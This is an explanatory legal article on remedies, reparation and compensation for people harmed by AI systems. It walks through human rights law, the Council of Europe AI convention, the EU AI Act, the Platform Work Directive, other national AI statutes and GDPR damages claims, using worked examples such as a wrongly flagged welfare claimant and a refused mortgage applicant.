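# Redress and rehabilitation for people harmed by AI systems: what the law provides and what it leaves open

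## What do redress and rehabilitation mean in law?

Redress means putting right a harm, and it covers both the procedure through which an injured person makes a claim and what that person receives at the end of it. Harm from artificial intelligence (AI) comes under several bodies of law that developed separately. Human rights law, data protection law, product liability law and the general law of civil wrongs all predate today's AI systems, while statutes about AI itself are recent. Lawyers in these fields use many of the same terms but do not always mean the same things by them.

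A remedy is a legal measure that a person can obtain, such as damages (money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay), a corrected record or a new decision. Reparation is the human rights term for the repair due to a victim. One of its five forms is rehabilitation, which means medical and psychological care, and legal and social services, that help a harmed person recover.

The vocabulary of redress varies between fields. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2024), notes in its guide to remedies for harm by businesses that "remedy" can mean the process, the outcome or both, and keeps "reparation" for the outcome. The UN Committee against Torture uses "redress" to cover both in its *General Comment No. 3* (2012). In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, the AI researchers Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) use "recourse" for halting a harm, "repair" for correcting it and "reparation"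 for compensating for it. Their "reparation" is therefore a payment, which is much narrower than what human rights lawyers mean by the word.

### The five forms of reparation

The UN General Assembly adopted the standard list of forms of reparation in December 2005, in its *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which lawyers usually call the Basic Principles. An invented case shows how the forms work together. A welfare agency uses a statistical model to identify likely fraud, and the model wrongly flags a mother of two. The agency stops her childcare benefit and demands that she repay three years of payments. She can no longer pay for childcare, loses her job, falls behind on the rent and becomes depressed.

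Restitution returns a person to the position they were in before the harm. Here the agency would cancel the debt, refund whatever she has already repaid and restart the benefit. Compensation is payment for losses that can be measured in money, such as her lost wages and the late fees on her rent. The General Assembly also listed lost opportunities in work and education. Rehabilitation would mean treatment for her depression and an adviser to deal with her landlord and creditors. The Assembly gave rehabilitation only one sentence, but listed eight items under the next form.

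Satisfaction is the acknowledgment of a wrong. The agency might apologise and write to her former employer to say that she committed no fraud. Guarantees of non-repetition are changes meant to stop the same harm from happening again. The agency might withdraw the model, or forbid staff to stop a benefit before someone has read the file.

She would probably need most of these at once, because restoring her benefit would not bring back her job and compensation would not clear her name. OHCHR expects remedies to be combined in this way, and it recommends asking the people affected what would count as a remedy for them. It also says reparation should be adequate (in proportion to the wrong and the harm), effective (ending the abuse and bringing the person as near as possible to where they would have been without it) and prompt.

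Under the Basic Principles, a person counts as a victim even if no one has identified the perpetrator, which is useful where several companies contributed to one AI system. The Assembly also asked states to try to set up national programmes to provide reparation and other assistance when the liable party cannot or will not pay.

### Why compensation and rehabilitation differ

The definitions of compensation and rehabilitation overlap. The General Assembly's list of losses that call for compensation includes the cost of medicine and of psychological and social services, so the mother's therapy could count as compensation if she receives money to pay for it, or as rehabilitation if she receives the therapy itself. *A practical guide to the Istanbul Protocol*, a handbook for lawyers in torture cases, accepts both routes but warns against confusing rehabilitation with a payment for loss.

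Compensation and rehabilitation differ mostly in how long they last. A court that awards compensation estimates the loss, the defendant pays, and the two sides have no further dealings. The mother ordinarily cannot return for more if the depression comes back four years later, and she keeps the money if she recovers in a month. Some legal systems soften this by allowing periodic payments. Rehabilitation is a service that lasts as long as it is needed. Someone has to assess what she needs, find a therapist, check later whether the treatment is working and change it if it is not. Because nobody knows the final cost at the start, a defendant has a good reason to prefer a single payment.

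Money also has advantages for the injured person. She can spend it as she likes and need never deal again with the organisation that harmed her. She may not want care from that organisation. For victims of torture and ill-treatment, the UN Committee against Torture addressed this concern by letting states fund private or charitable services instead of running their own, and by calling the victim's participation in choosing the provider essential. It also holds that a state does not meet its obligations to torture victims by offering only money. It is much less clear how far any comparable duty applies outside torture and ill-treatment.

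### Why the Basic Principles do not settle AI cases

None of this gives the mother in the example a claim. The General Assembly intended the Basic Principles for gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war, which are so grave that they are "an affront to human dignity". Its list of guarantees of non-repetition begins with civilian control of the armed forces, which suggests the kind of wrongs its members had in mind. The Assembly also stated that the document creates no new legal obligations and only describes ways of carrying out existing ones.

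So anyone who wants all five forms for AI harm has to argue for them. There is something to argue from. The Assembly expressly left intact the right to a remedy and reparation for victims of *all* human rights violations, gross or not. OHCHR points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, requires states to ensure an effective remedy for any person whose rights they violate, and it uses the same five categories for harm by businesses in general. (OHCHR's guide is itself only an explanation, and adds no duties.)

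Human rights law still leaves two gaps. First, human rights treaties mainly bind states. When a company does the harm, the victim's claim under human rights law rests chiefly on the state's duty to protect people from companies, and it usually becomes a claim against the company only through domestic law. Second, the harm has to affect a human right. Equal treatment is plainly at stake if a bank's scoring model marks women down. It is harder to name the right when the model misreads a payslip and the bank turns away a good borrower, even though the borrower suffers a financial loss.

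### Procedure and substance

Redress has a procedural side, which includes complaint, explanation, human review and court, and a substantive side, which is what the person gets, such as the loan, a sum of money or a corrected file. A person can use every procedural right available and still receive nothing. Suppose the borrower complains. The bank answers within a week, explains which entries lowered the score, and has a loan officer look at the application again. The officer confirms the refusal, and a court later finds that the bank followed the rules.

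OHCHR cautions that accessible procedures do not in themselves ensure an effective remedy, and the United Nations working group on business and human rights also distinguished an effective mechanism from an effective remedy in a 2017 report. A company can also provide the substance of a remedy without the procedure, for example by quietly refunding everyone its pricing software overcharged without giving them a chance to dispute the amount.

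Human review is hard to classify as either procedure or remedy. The right to have a person reconsider a decision is procedural, but a new decision in the applicant's favour is a remedy, and often the one the applicant most wants.

### Liability and damage

To win compensation in court, an injured person generally has to show that someone is liable, meaning legally responsible. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant acted wrongly, for example that a company sold a diagnostic tool without testing it on the kinds of patients it would be used on. The company is likely to hold much of the evidence. Under strict liability for a defective product, the claimant does not have to prove fault, only the defect, the damage and the link between them, and the maker cannot escape liability simply by showing that it took care. This can still be hard, because it is not obvious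 what counts as a defect in a system whose own makers expect it to be wrong some of the time.

Damage can be material or non-material. Material damage is financial or physical loss, such as a hospital bill, lost wages or a wrecked car. Non-material damage is harm that is not financial, such as distress, fear or loss of reputation. Human rights texts call it "moral" or "non-pecuniary" damage. One type of material damage is pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The borrower who has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere has suffered pure economic loss. Courts in many countries are more reluctant to award compensation for this than for the cost of a broken leg.

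Much therefore depends on what the AI system injured. The examples below are illustrations.

| What the system injures | Example | Material damage | Non-material damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A driver-assistance system fails to brake for a pedestrian | Hospital bills, lost wages | Pain |
| Mental health | A chatbot feeds a user's delusions for weeks | Cost of treatment, lost wages | Fear, distress |
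| Money | A scoring system wrongly refuses a mortgage | A dearer loan | Worry |
| Liberty | Police arrest the wrong person on a face-recognition match | Lawyer's fees, lost pay | Time in a cell, humiliation |
| Reputation | A chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person | Lost clients | Damaged standing |
| Equal treatment | A hiring tool ranks older applicants lower | Lost salary | The indignity of discrimination |

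A single event often causes several kinds of harm. A man whom police wrongly arrest loses his liberty, may also lose his job and his standing with the neighbours, and may sleep badly for a year.

Legal definitions of harm also vary. The General Assembly's definition of a victim includes people who suffer physical or mental injury, emotional suffering, economic loss or substantial impairment of fundamental rights. That covers every row above, provided that the violation was grave enough. The European Union's AI Act, its general statute on AI, uses a narrower concept, the "serious incident", for reporting to authorities, not for compensation. The definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lost loan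 or a ruined reputation seems to qualify only if it involves such a breach.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

Suppose a software company develops a credit-scoring system and sells it to a bank, which uses it to refuse a mortgage to a woman who has never heard of the software company. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and for professional purposes.

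The mortgage applicant, who never uses the scoring system, is the affected person, meaning someone on whom an AI system has an effect, whether or not they use it. EU legislators did not define the term, although the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms that the Act applies to affected persons located in the Union. Someone who talks to a chatbot at home is not a deployer, because their use is private, but they are also an affected person if the chatbot harms them.

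An organisation can change roles or hold two at once. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both provider and deployer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a bank can also become the provider of a high-risk system it bought if it puts its own brand on the system or substantially modifies it. The Act uses the label "high-risk" for uses that carry especially demanding duties. The list at artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat these as distinct uses, with creditworthiness being a person's ability and willingness to pay and the score being a number that represents it. The Commission takes the view that human involvement does not affect the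 classification, so the bank's system would still be high-risk if an employee signed off each refusal.

Many real cases are more complex than this example of two companies and one applicant. Hopkins and colleagues describe supply chains that run from cloud computing firms through data suppliers and model developers to the business that deals with the customer. If the scoring system rests on another company's model, the applicant's letter names only the bank, even though the error behind the refusal may have begun two or three contracts away.

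## Do the AI treaty and AI statutes give an injured person a claim?

The AI treaty and AI statutes mostly do not give an injured person a right to money, care or a changed decision. They usually let an affected person complain to a regulator, and some let them demand an explanation or human review. Most leave payment to other laws. The clearest exception is a European Union directive on platform work, which covers couriers, drivers and others who get work through an app. General human rights law goes further than the AI statutes, but it is less specific and mainly binds states.

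### The general right to an effective remedy

Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ensure an effective remedy, have a competent authority decide each claim, and enforce any remedy granted. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, explained in its General Comment No. 31 (2004) that a state has not met its duty to provide an effective remedy until it makes reparation to the victim. In the Committee's view, that generally means compensation and, where appropriate, restitution, rehabilitation and satisfaction. This gives some support for rehabilitation outside the gross violations that the Basic Principles address. The support is weak because the Committee did not explain when rehabilitation is appropriate, and its comments are authoritative but do not formally bind states.

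Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority, which need not be a court. It applies only if the complainant has an arguable case that the state has breached another right in the Convention. A remedy can count as effective even if the complainant loses.

The mother whose welfare agency stopped her childcare benefit after a false fraud flag could probably meet this test. The agency is a public body, and the European Court of Human Rights treats a benefit that someone is legally entitled to as property. If the national authorities did not put this right, she could apply to that court, which can award "just satisfaction" under Article 41. In practice this is a sum of money, which she could spend on therapy.

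The woman whose bank refused her a mortgage is in a weaker position, because the bank is a private company. The closest thing to an international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not binding. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm to human rights should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. Principle 31 contains the criteria for judging complaint procedures outside the courts, such as a bank's complaints desk or an ombudsman:

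- **Legitimate:** the people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
- **Accessible:** people know about it and can get help in using it.
- **Predictable:** the steps, the likely time and the possible outcomes are clear in advance.
- **Equitable:** the complainant has fair access to information, advice and expertise.
- **Transparent:** the parties hear how the case is progressing, and the public can see how well the procedure works.
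- **Rights-compatible:** outcomes and remedies accord with human rights.
- **A source of continuous learning:** the operator uses complaints to prevent later harm.

A company that runs its own procedure should also consult the people who will use it. Nearly all of these criteria concern how a procedure works, and only rights-compatibility directly concerns what the complainant receives. Equity may be the hardest criterion to satisfy for AI, because the bank holds the score, the data behind it and the contract with the software company, while the applicant has only a letter.

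The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to organisations that buy AI systems from others. The UN working group on business and human rights drew on written submissions from more than 75 states, businesses, civil society groups and academics, and concluded that existing routes to a remedy were "struggling to keep up" with the spread of AI. It holds that a company's responsibility to respect human rights extends to systems that someone else developed. It also holds that people whose rights are harmed through such systems should have access to effective remedies, so on this view the bank cannot simply send the applicant to its supplier.

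### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2024), which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. Two of the treaty's articles deal with remedies and procedural safeguards.

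In late November 2026 the treaty was not yet in force. It enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have consented to be bound by it. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but counts only towards the five because it is not a member state. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified it on 28 October, and the Council of Europe had recorded no further ratification by 26 November (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). Three more ratifications are therefore needed, at least two of them from member states. Even if all three came in December 2026, the treaty would not apply until 1 April 2027. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States,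 Canada and Japan. Signing alone does not oblige them to provide the treaty's remedies.

#### What states must provide

Article 14 requires each party to ensure "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI systems. This duty has two limits. It applies only to the extent that the state's other international obligations already require a remedy, and it has to be consistent with the state's own legal system. In the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. States can comply by applying the laws and institutions they already have. (The report is an aid to reading the treaty and not an authoritative interpretation of it.)

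The treaty mostly adds duties about information. If the mother's country were a party, it would have to ensure that someone documents the fraud model and how the agency uses it. It would also have to ensure that this information reaches bodies with a right of access, such as an equality authority, and, "where appropriate and applicable", the mother herself. The information would have to be sufficient for her to contest the decision to stop her benefit and, where relevant, the use of the model itself. Being able to contest the model's use could matter a good deal, because an ordinary appeal deals with one decision and leaves the system running. The country would also have to give her an effective way to complain to a competent authority. The drafters add that effective redress may sometimes include complaints by public interest organisations.

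Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards wherever an AI system significantly affects human rights. The drafters give the example of human review, before or after the decision, by people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. States must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

The treaty's duties to document and disclose cover only systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and its duty to make decisions contestable covers only those that an AI system made or "substantially informed". The drafters left each state to define these expressions, so the reach of these duties depends heavily on the state. Suppose the fraud model only ranks files by suspicion, and a caseworker reads the mother's file and stops the benefit. States could disagree about whether the ranking substantially informed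 that decision. They can also restrict disclosure for reasons of public order or security, and they need not apply the treaty at all to AI activities that protect national security.

#### Compensation, rehabilitation and enforcement

Neither article mentions compensation or rehabilitation. According to the explanatory report, a remedy is effective if it can directly put right the situation the person complains of. Restarting the mother's benefit would fit that description, but it is much less clear that treating her depression would.

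The AI treaty addresses compensation indirectly. Its drafters tied the phrase "violations of human rights" to established ideas in older treaties. They cited, among other provisions, Article 41 of the European Convention, on just satisfaction, and Article 63 of the American Convention on Human Rights, under which a court can order fair compensation. A state that already owes compensation under one of those treaties therefore still owes it when the violation involves AI, but the AI treaty imposes no new duty to pay on other states.

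The drafters concentrated on information because people may not realise that an AI system has affected their rights, or may lack the information they need to use the procedures open to them. If that is the main obstacle, disclosure makes existing remedies usable, and a new right to damages would add little. This reasoning is persuasive for countries whose courts and complaint bodies already work well. Disclosure does much less for someone who learns exactly how the model failed but lives where national law provides no compensation for the loss.

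The treaty also gives injured people no international body to complain to. Parties report on what they have done, meet in a conference, and settle disputes with each other by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each party must set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. An injured person would have to go to a national court, a national regulator or that oversight body.

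#### Companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations to other companies or to take "other appropriate measures". The working group told the UN Human Rights Council that this choice creates a gap in protection. In their declarations, Norway undertook to apply the obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures.

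In its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database, the European Union says it will apply the treaty's obligations to companies by implementing its AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. How much the treaty's remedy articles help someone harmed by a bank or a software company in the EU therefore depends heavily on the AI Act and those other laws.

### Complaint and explanation under the EU AI Act

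The AI Act has a short section headed "Remedies", which consists of Articles 85, 86 and 87. None of them provides for payment.

| Article | Who can use it | To whom they turn | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85, complaint | Any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | The national market surveillance authority, which polices compliance | The authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision |
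| 86, explanation | A person subject to a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The deployer | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| 87, reporting | People who learn of a breach through their work | Their organisation's reporting channel or an authority | Protection from retaliation under the EU's whistleblower directive |

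#### What a complaint leads to

Almost anyone can complain under Article 85, including a journalist or charity that did not suffer the harm. The authority can investigate, require the company to correct the system, restrict its use or have it withdrawn from the market. Those measures may protect the next applicant, but Article 85 does not require the authority to decide whether this applicant should have been given her mortgage, and it gives the authority no power to award her money.

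The Act also doesn't guarantee her a part in the proceedings. Under the rules for the EU's own institutions, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any complainants must be "associated closely with the proceedings" when the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an institution. The Act has no equivalent provision for a person who complains to a national authority about a bank. National law may still give her a right to be heard or to challenge the authority's inaction in court.

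#### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 is narrower, covering only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The mortgage applicant would probably qualify, because credit scoring is on the list. So would the mother, if the fraud model falls within the entry for systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

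If a chatbot feeds a man's delusions for weeks, he ordinarily cannot use Article 86, because nobody has made a decision about him and a general chatbot is not on the list of high-risk systems merely because it can do harm. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so data protection law is important even for people who do qualify.

An explanation may still help the applicant. If the bank discloses that the score rested on a debt she never owed, she can take that evidence to a complaints body, a regulator or a court. But the article does not require the bank to correct the decision or have a person review it.

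#### From what date

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, left Articles 85 to 87 unchanged. These articles have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under *Article 113, EU AI Act*, so people can already complain about breaches of those parts of the Act that apply.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III. Those sections contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before that date, so nobody can yet demand an explanation. An applicant could answer that legislators chose not to postpone Article 86, and that the list it refers to is in an annex, not in the delayed sections. The wording does not settle the question, but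 the bank's argument seems stronger because the classification rule gives the list its legal effect.

The same postponement also covers Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system from Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. Until December 2027, an applicant who wants to rely on Article 86 may first have to guess that such a system was involved.

Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought its scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or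 not the design changes. The mother's agency could therefore lawfully run an old model for several years before she could rely on Article 86.

#### Fines and damages

The Act's penalties are large, but they do not go to the injured person. A company that engages in a prohibited AI practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For many other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can impose fines under its new powers, and that money goes to the EU budget.

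The Act sets a €15 million ceiling on national fines for certain breaches, but refusing an explanation is not one of them. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so a national legislature can still punish a refusal, but the amount may differ from country to country. The omnibus closed this gap for the systems that the AI Office supervises, where infringing any applicable provision can lead to a fine.

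Injured people have some indirect influence on the size of a fine. According to the text in Osborne Clarke, authorities should consider how many people were affected, the damage they suffered and anything the company did to mitigate it. A bank under investigation therefore has a reason to refund customers early, but customers cannot insist on a refund, and the authority can weigh it against many other factors.

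Legislators deliberately left a right to damages out of the AI Act. They stated in its preamble that existing rights to compensation, including those under product liability law, remain unaffected. The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. An injured person therefore has to bring a claim under another law and use the AI Act to support it. Under German law, for example, someone who breaches a statute meant to protect others can be liable for the resulting damage. A court would have to decide whether a particular duty in the AI Act has that purpose. A duty to test a hiring system for bias seems more likely to qualify than a duty to register the system in a database.

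Consumer organisations can also enforce the Act through representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many injured people. Article 110 added the Act to the list of laws that can be enforced this way, and the omnibus made that article applicable from 27 July 2026. These lawsuits can seek compensation only where EU or national law already entitles the consumers to it. Article 110 therefore makes some existing claims easier to bring but doesn't create a new one.

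### Statutes in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, contains no right to damages, so an injured person has to rely on general civil law or another statute. The Act resembles the EU's approach. It recognises affected persons as a category and provides that they should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's final output, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for loan screening and hiring, must plan for user protection and human oversight. The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large bank.

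Under the AI law as Colorado passed it in 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205), a person refused a loan, a job or a home partly because of an AI system could obtain the main reasons, correct wrong personal data, and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. This would help the mortgage applicant more than Article 86, because a corrected file and a second look might get her the loan. However, only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, and it gave individuals no right to sue for a breach. Industry groups still attacked it as too burdensome, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for changes.

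Brazil's AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) is unusual in dealing directly with civil liability. The first draft would have made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable for damage and presumed fault in other cases. The version the Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies is considerably weaker. It leaves liability largely to existing consumer and civil law, but allows a judge to shift the burden of proof to the defendant where the victim is at a disadvantage or the nature of the system makes proof too difficult. Shifting the burden may help claimants more than it seems to, because Brazilian consumer law already imposes strict liability on many businesses, and evidence is what claimants in AI cases most often lack.

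The Australian government announced in November 2024 that it would legislate for a "digital duty of care", which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to their users. The duty could cover injuries that a right to an explanation does not address, such as the effects of harmful content on a teenager's mental health. A user could seek the cost of treatment from the platform if individuals can sue for a breach, but may receive nothing if only the regulator can act, even if the platform pays a heavy penalty.

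### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024, the European Union adopted a directive that goes further for platform workers. If an automated system suspends a courier's account because it wrongly flags a fault in her phone's location signal as fraud, she can demand an explanation from the platform and speak to a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. The platform must give her written reasons for the suspension. She can also ask it to review the decision, and it must send her a substantiated reply within two weeks.

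If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer "adequate compensation for the damage sustained". It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which can mean modifying the system or no longer using it. Member states must ensure that workers have access to impartial dispute resolution and a right to redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive.

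In reparation terms, this combines restitution, compensation and guarantees of non-repetition. The directive does not mention rehabilitation. A courier who became ill after losing her income could try to recover the cost of treatment as part of her damage, but the platform would have no express duty to arrange care. National law and the courts would determine what "adequate" means.

The directive could go so far partly because the parties already have a relationship. The platform knows who the courier is, pays her, and can restore her account in minutes. The same duty is harder to design for a software company whose system contributed to a bank's refusal of someone the company has never dealt with.

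Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that has missed the deadline, the courier generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private platform, because directives bind states. She may be able to claim damages from the state for its delay if she can show that the breach was sufficiently serious and caused her loss.

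## What can be claimed under data protection law?

In the European Union, the main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 82 entitles anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR to compensation, a right that legislators left out of the AI Act. Other articles let people see their data, correct it and contest some automated decisions. The GDPR covers data processing in general, but it usually applies to AI systems that make decisions about people because they nearly always process personal data.

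Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the mortgage example the bank is a controller, and so is a credit agency that calculates scores from its own files. A software company that sold the bank a scoring program but never handles applicants' data is normally outside the GDPR, so the applicant has no claim against it under Article 82. A separate EU directive covers police investigations and includes its own right to compensation. The man whom police arrested on a false face-recognition match would have to rely on his country's law implementing that directive.

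### Access and explanation

A claimant usually starts with Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and to information about where it came from and who received it. The request is normally free. The organisation has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. If it made a significant decision solely by automated means, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

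The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending a complex formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. For now, the GDPR is a more dependable route to an explanation than Article 86 of the AI Act, whose starting date is open to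 dispute.

Access requests can also produce evidence for a lawsuit. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data to find out how the company's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

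A company can refuse an "excessive" request for personal data, but the CJEU limited such refusals in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for his data shortly afterwards, and demanded compensation when the optician refused (€1,000, according to the law firm CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR*). The optician argued that he did this to one business after another. The Court held that a company may refuse even a first request, but only exceptionally, and only if it proves that the person had an abusive intention, such as manufacturing a claim for damages. An applicant who requests her data to find out why her bank turned her down does not have that intention.

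### Correction and erasure

If the bank's file lists a debt that the applicant never owed, Article 16 obliges the bank to correct the entry without undue delay. The bank must also tell everyone to whom it disclosed the wrong entry, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

A score is harder to correct than a record of a debt. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), which concerned an exam script under the GDPR's predecessor, the CJEU held that an assessment of a person can be personal data, but that its accuracy depends on the purpose for which it was collected. A candidate therefore cannot use data protection law to correct wrong answers after the exam. Similarly, a score that puts a borrower's risk of default at 30% is not inaccurate merely because she would have repaid. She has a much better case if the score was calculated from false data.

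In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian user that he had murdered two of his children. The language model contains no entry about him that an engineer could edit. The developer can filter the output, but it is unsettled whether a filter satisfies Article 16 if the model would still generate the claim without it.

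Article 17 lets people demand erasure, for example of data that an organisation processed unlawfully. When a court released someone from their remaining debts, SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, used to keep a record of this for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted it after six months. In December 2023 the CJEU held that a credit agency may not keep such a record longer than the public register does (C-26/22 and C-64/22). The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to perform a public task or to deal with legal claims. The mother whose childcare benefit stopped may not want the agency to erase her file, because it is her evidence.

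Neither article expressly requires an organisation to make its decision again. If the bank deletes the false debt but leaves the refusal in place, the applicant has to reapply or challenge the refusal on another ground.

### Limits on automated decisions

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

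For years, lenders and credit agencies could each say the other was responsible. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and made no loan decisions, while the banks that made those decisions did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a case brought by a woman whose loan application had failed, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency then needs one of the three exceptions and must give the applicant an explanation.

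The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. This helps applicants claim damages, because a company breaches the GDPR as soon as it makes the decision, unless an exception applies.

A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and the drivers challenged this in court. Turki reports that the Dutch court found, for three of them, that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

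The mother's case would depend on similar facts. If the caseworker really examined her file and could have continued her benefit, Article 22 probably does not apply. If caseworkers nearly always follow the flag, she could cite *SCHUFA Holding* to argue that the flag was itself the decision. Even then, national law may authorise the agency's system, and the right to human intervention would entitle her to a new review of her case but not to the benefit.

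### Complaint and court action

Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone can complain free of charge to a data protection authority. The authority can order a company to answer an access request, correct a file or stop processing data, and it can impose a fine. The GDPR does not give it the power to award damages. The complainant can go to court if the authority does not report on progress within three months, but cannot insist on a particular sanction. In *Land Hessen* (C-768/21, 2024), the CJEU held that an authority need not impose a fine or any other corrective measure if the company has already dealt with the breach and no action by the authority is needed to ensure compliance.

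Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue the controller directly, usually in their own country. De Gregorio and Demkova point out in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age* (2024) that the CJEU once accepted a Slovak rule requiring people to go to the authority before the court, reasoning that this would reduce the courts' workload. That case, *Puškár*, concerned the GDPR's predecessor. In a 2023 Hungarian case (C-132/21), the Court held that people can use the GDPR's complaint and court procedures at the same time and independently of each other, so a rule like Slovakia's would be harder to defend today.

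A claimant may also want a court order that forbids the company to repeat the breach. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR itself does not provide for such preventive orders, but that national law may (discussed in the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR*, 2025).

### The three elements of a damages claim

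A claim under Article 82 of the GDPR requires an infringement of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between the two. The burden of proof is divided between the parties.

| What is in dispute | Who has to prove it | In the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | The applicant identifies the breach, but the controller must be able to show that it followed the GDPR's basic principles, such as accuracy and security | Whether the bank took reasonable steps to keep its file correct |
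| Damage | The applicant | Extra interest on a dearer loan, or distress |
| Causal link | The applicant | Whether the bank would have lent to her if it had complied |
| Responsibility | The controller, which must prove that it was in no way responsible | Whether the false entry was entirely someone else's doing |

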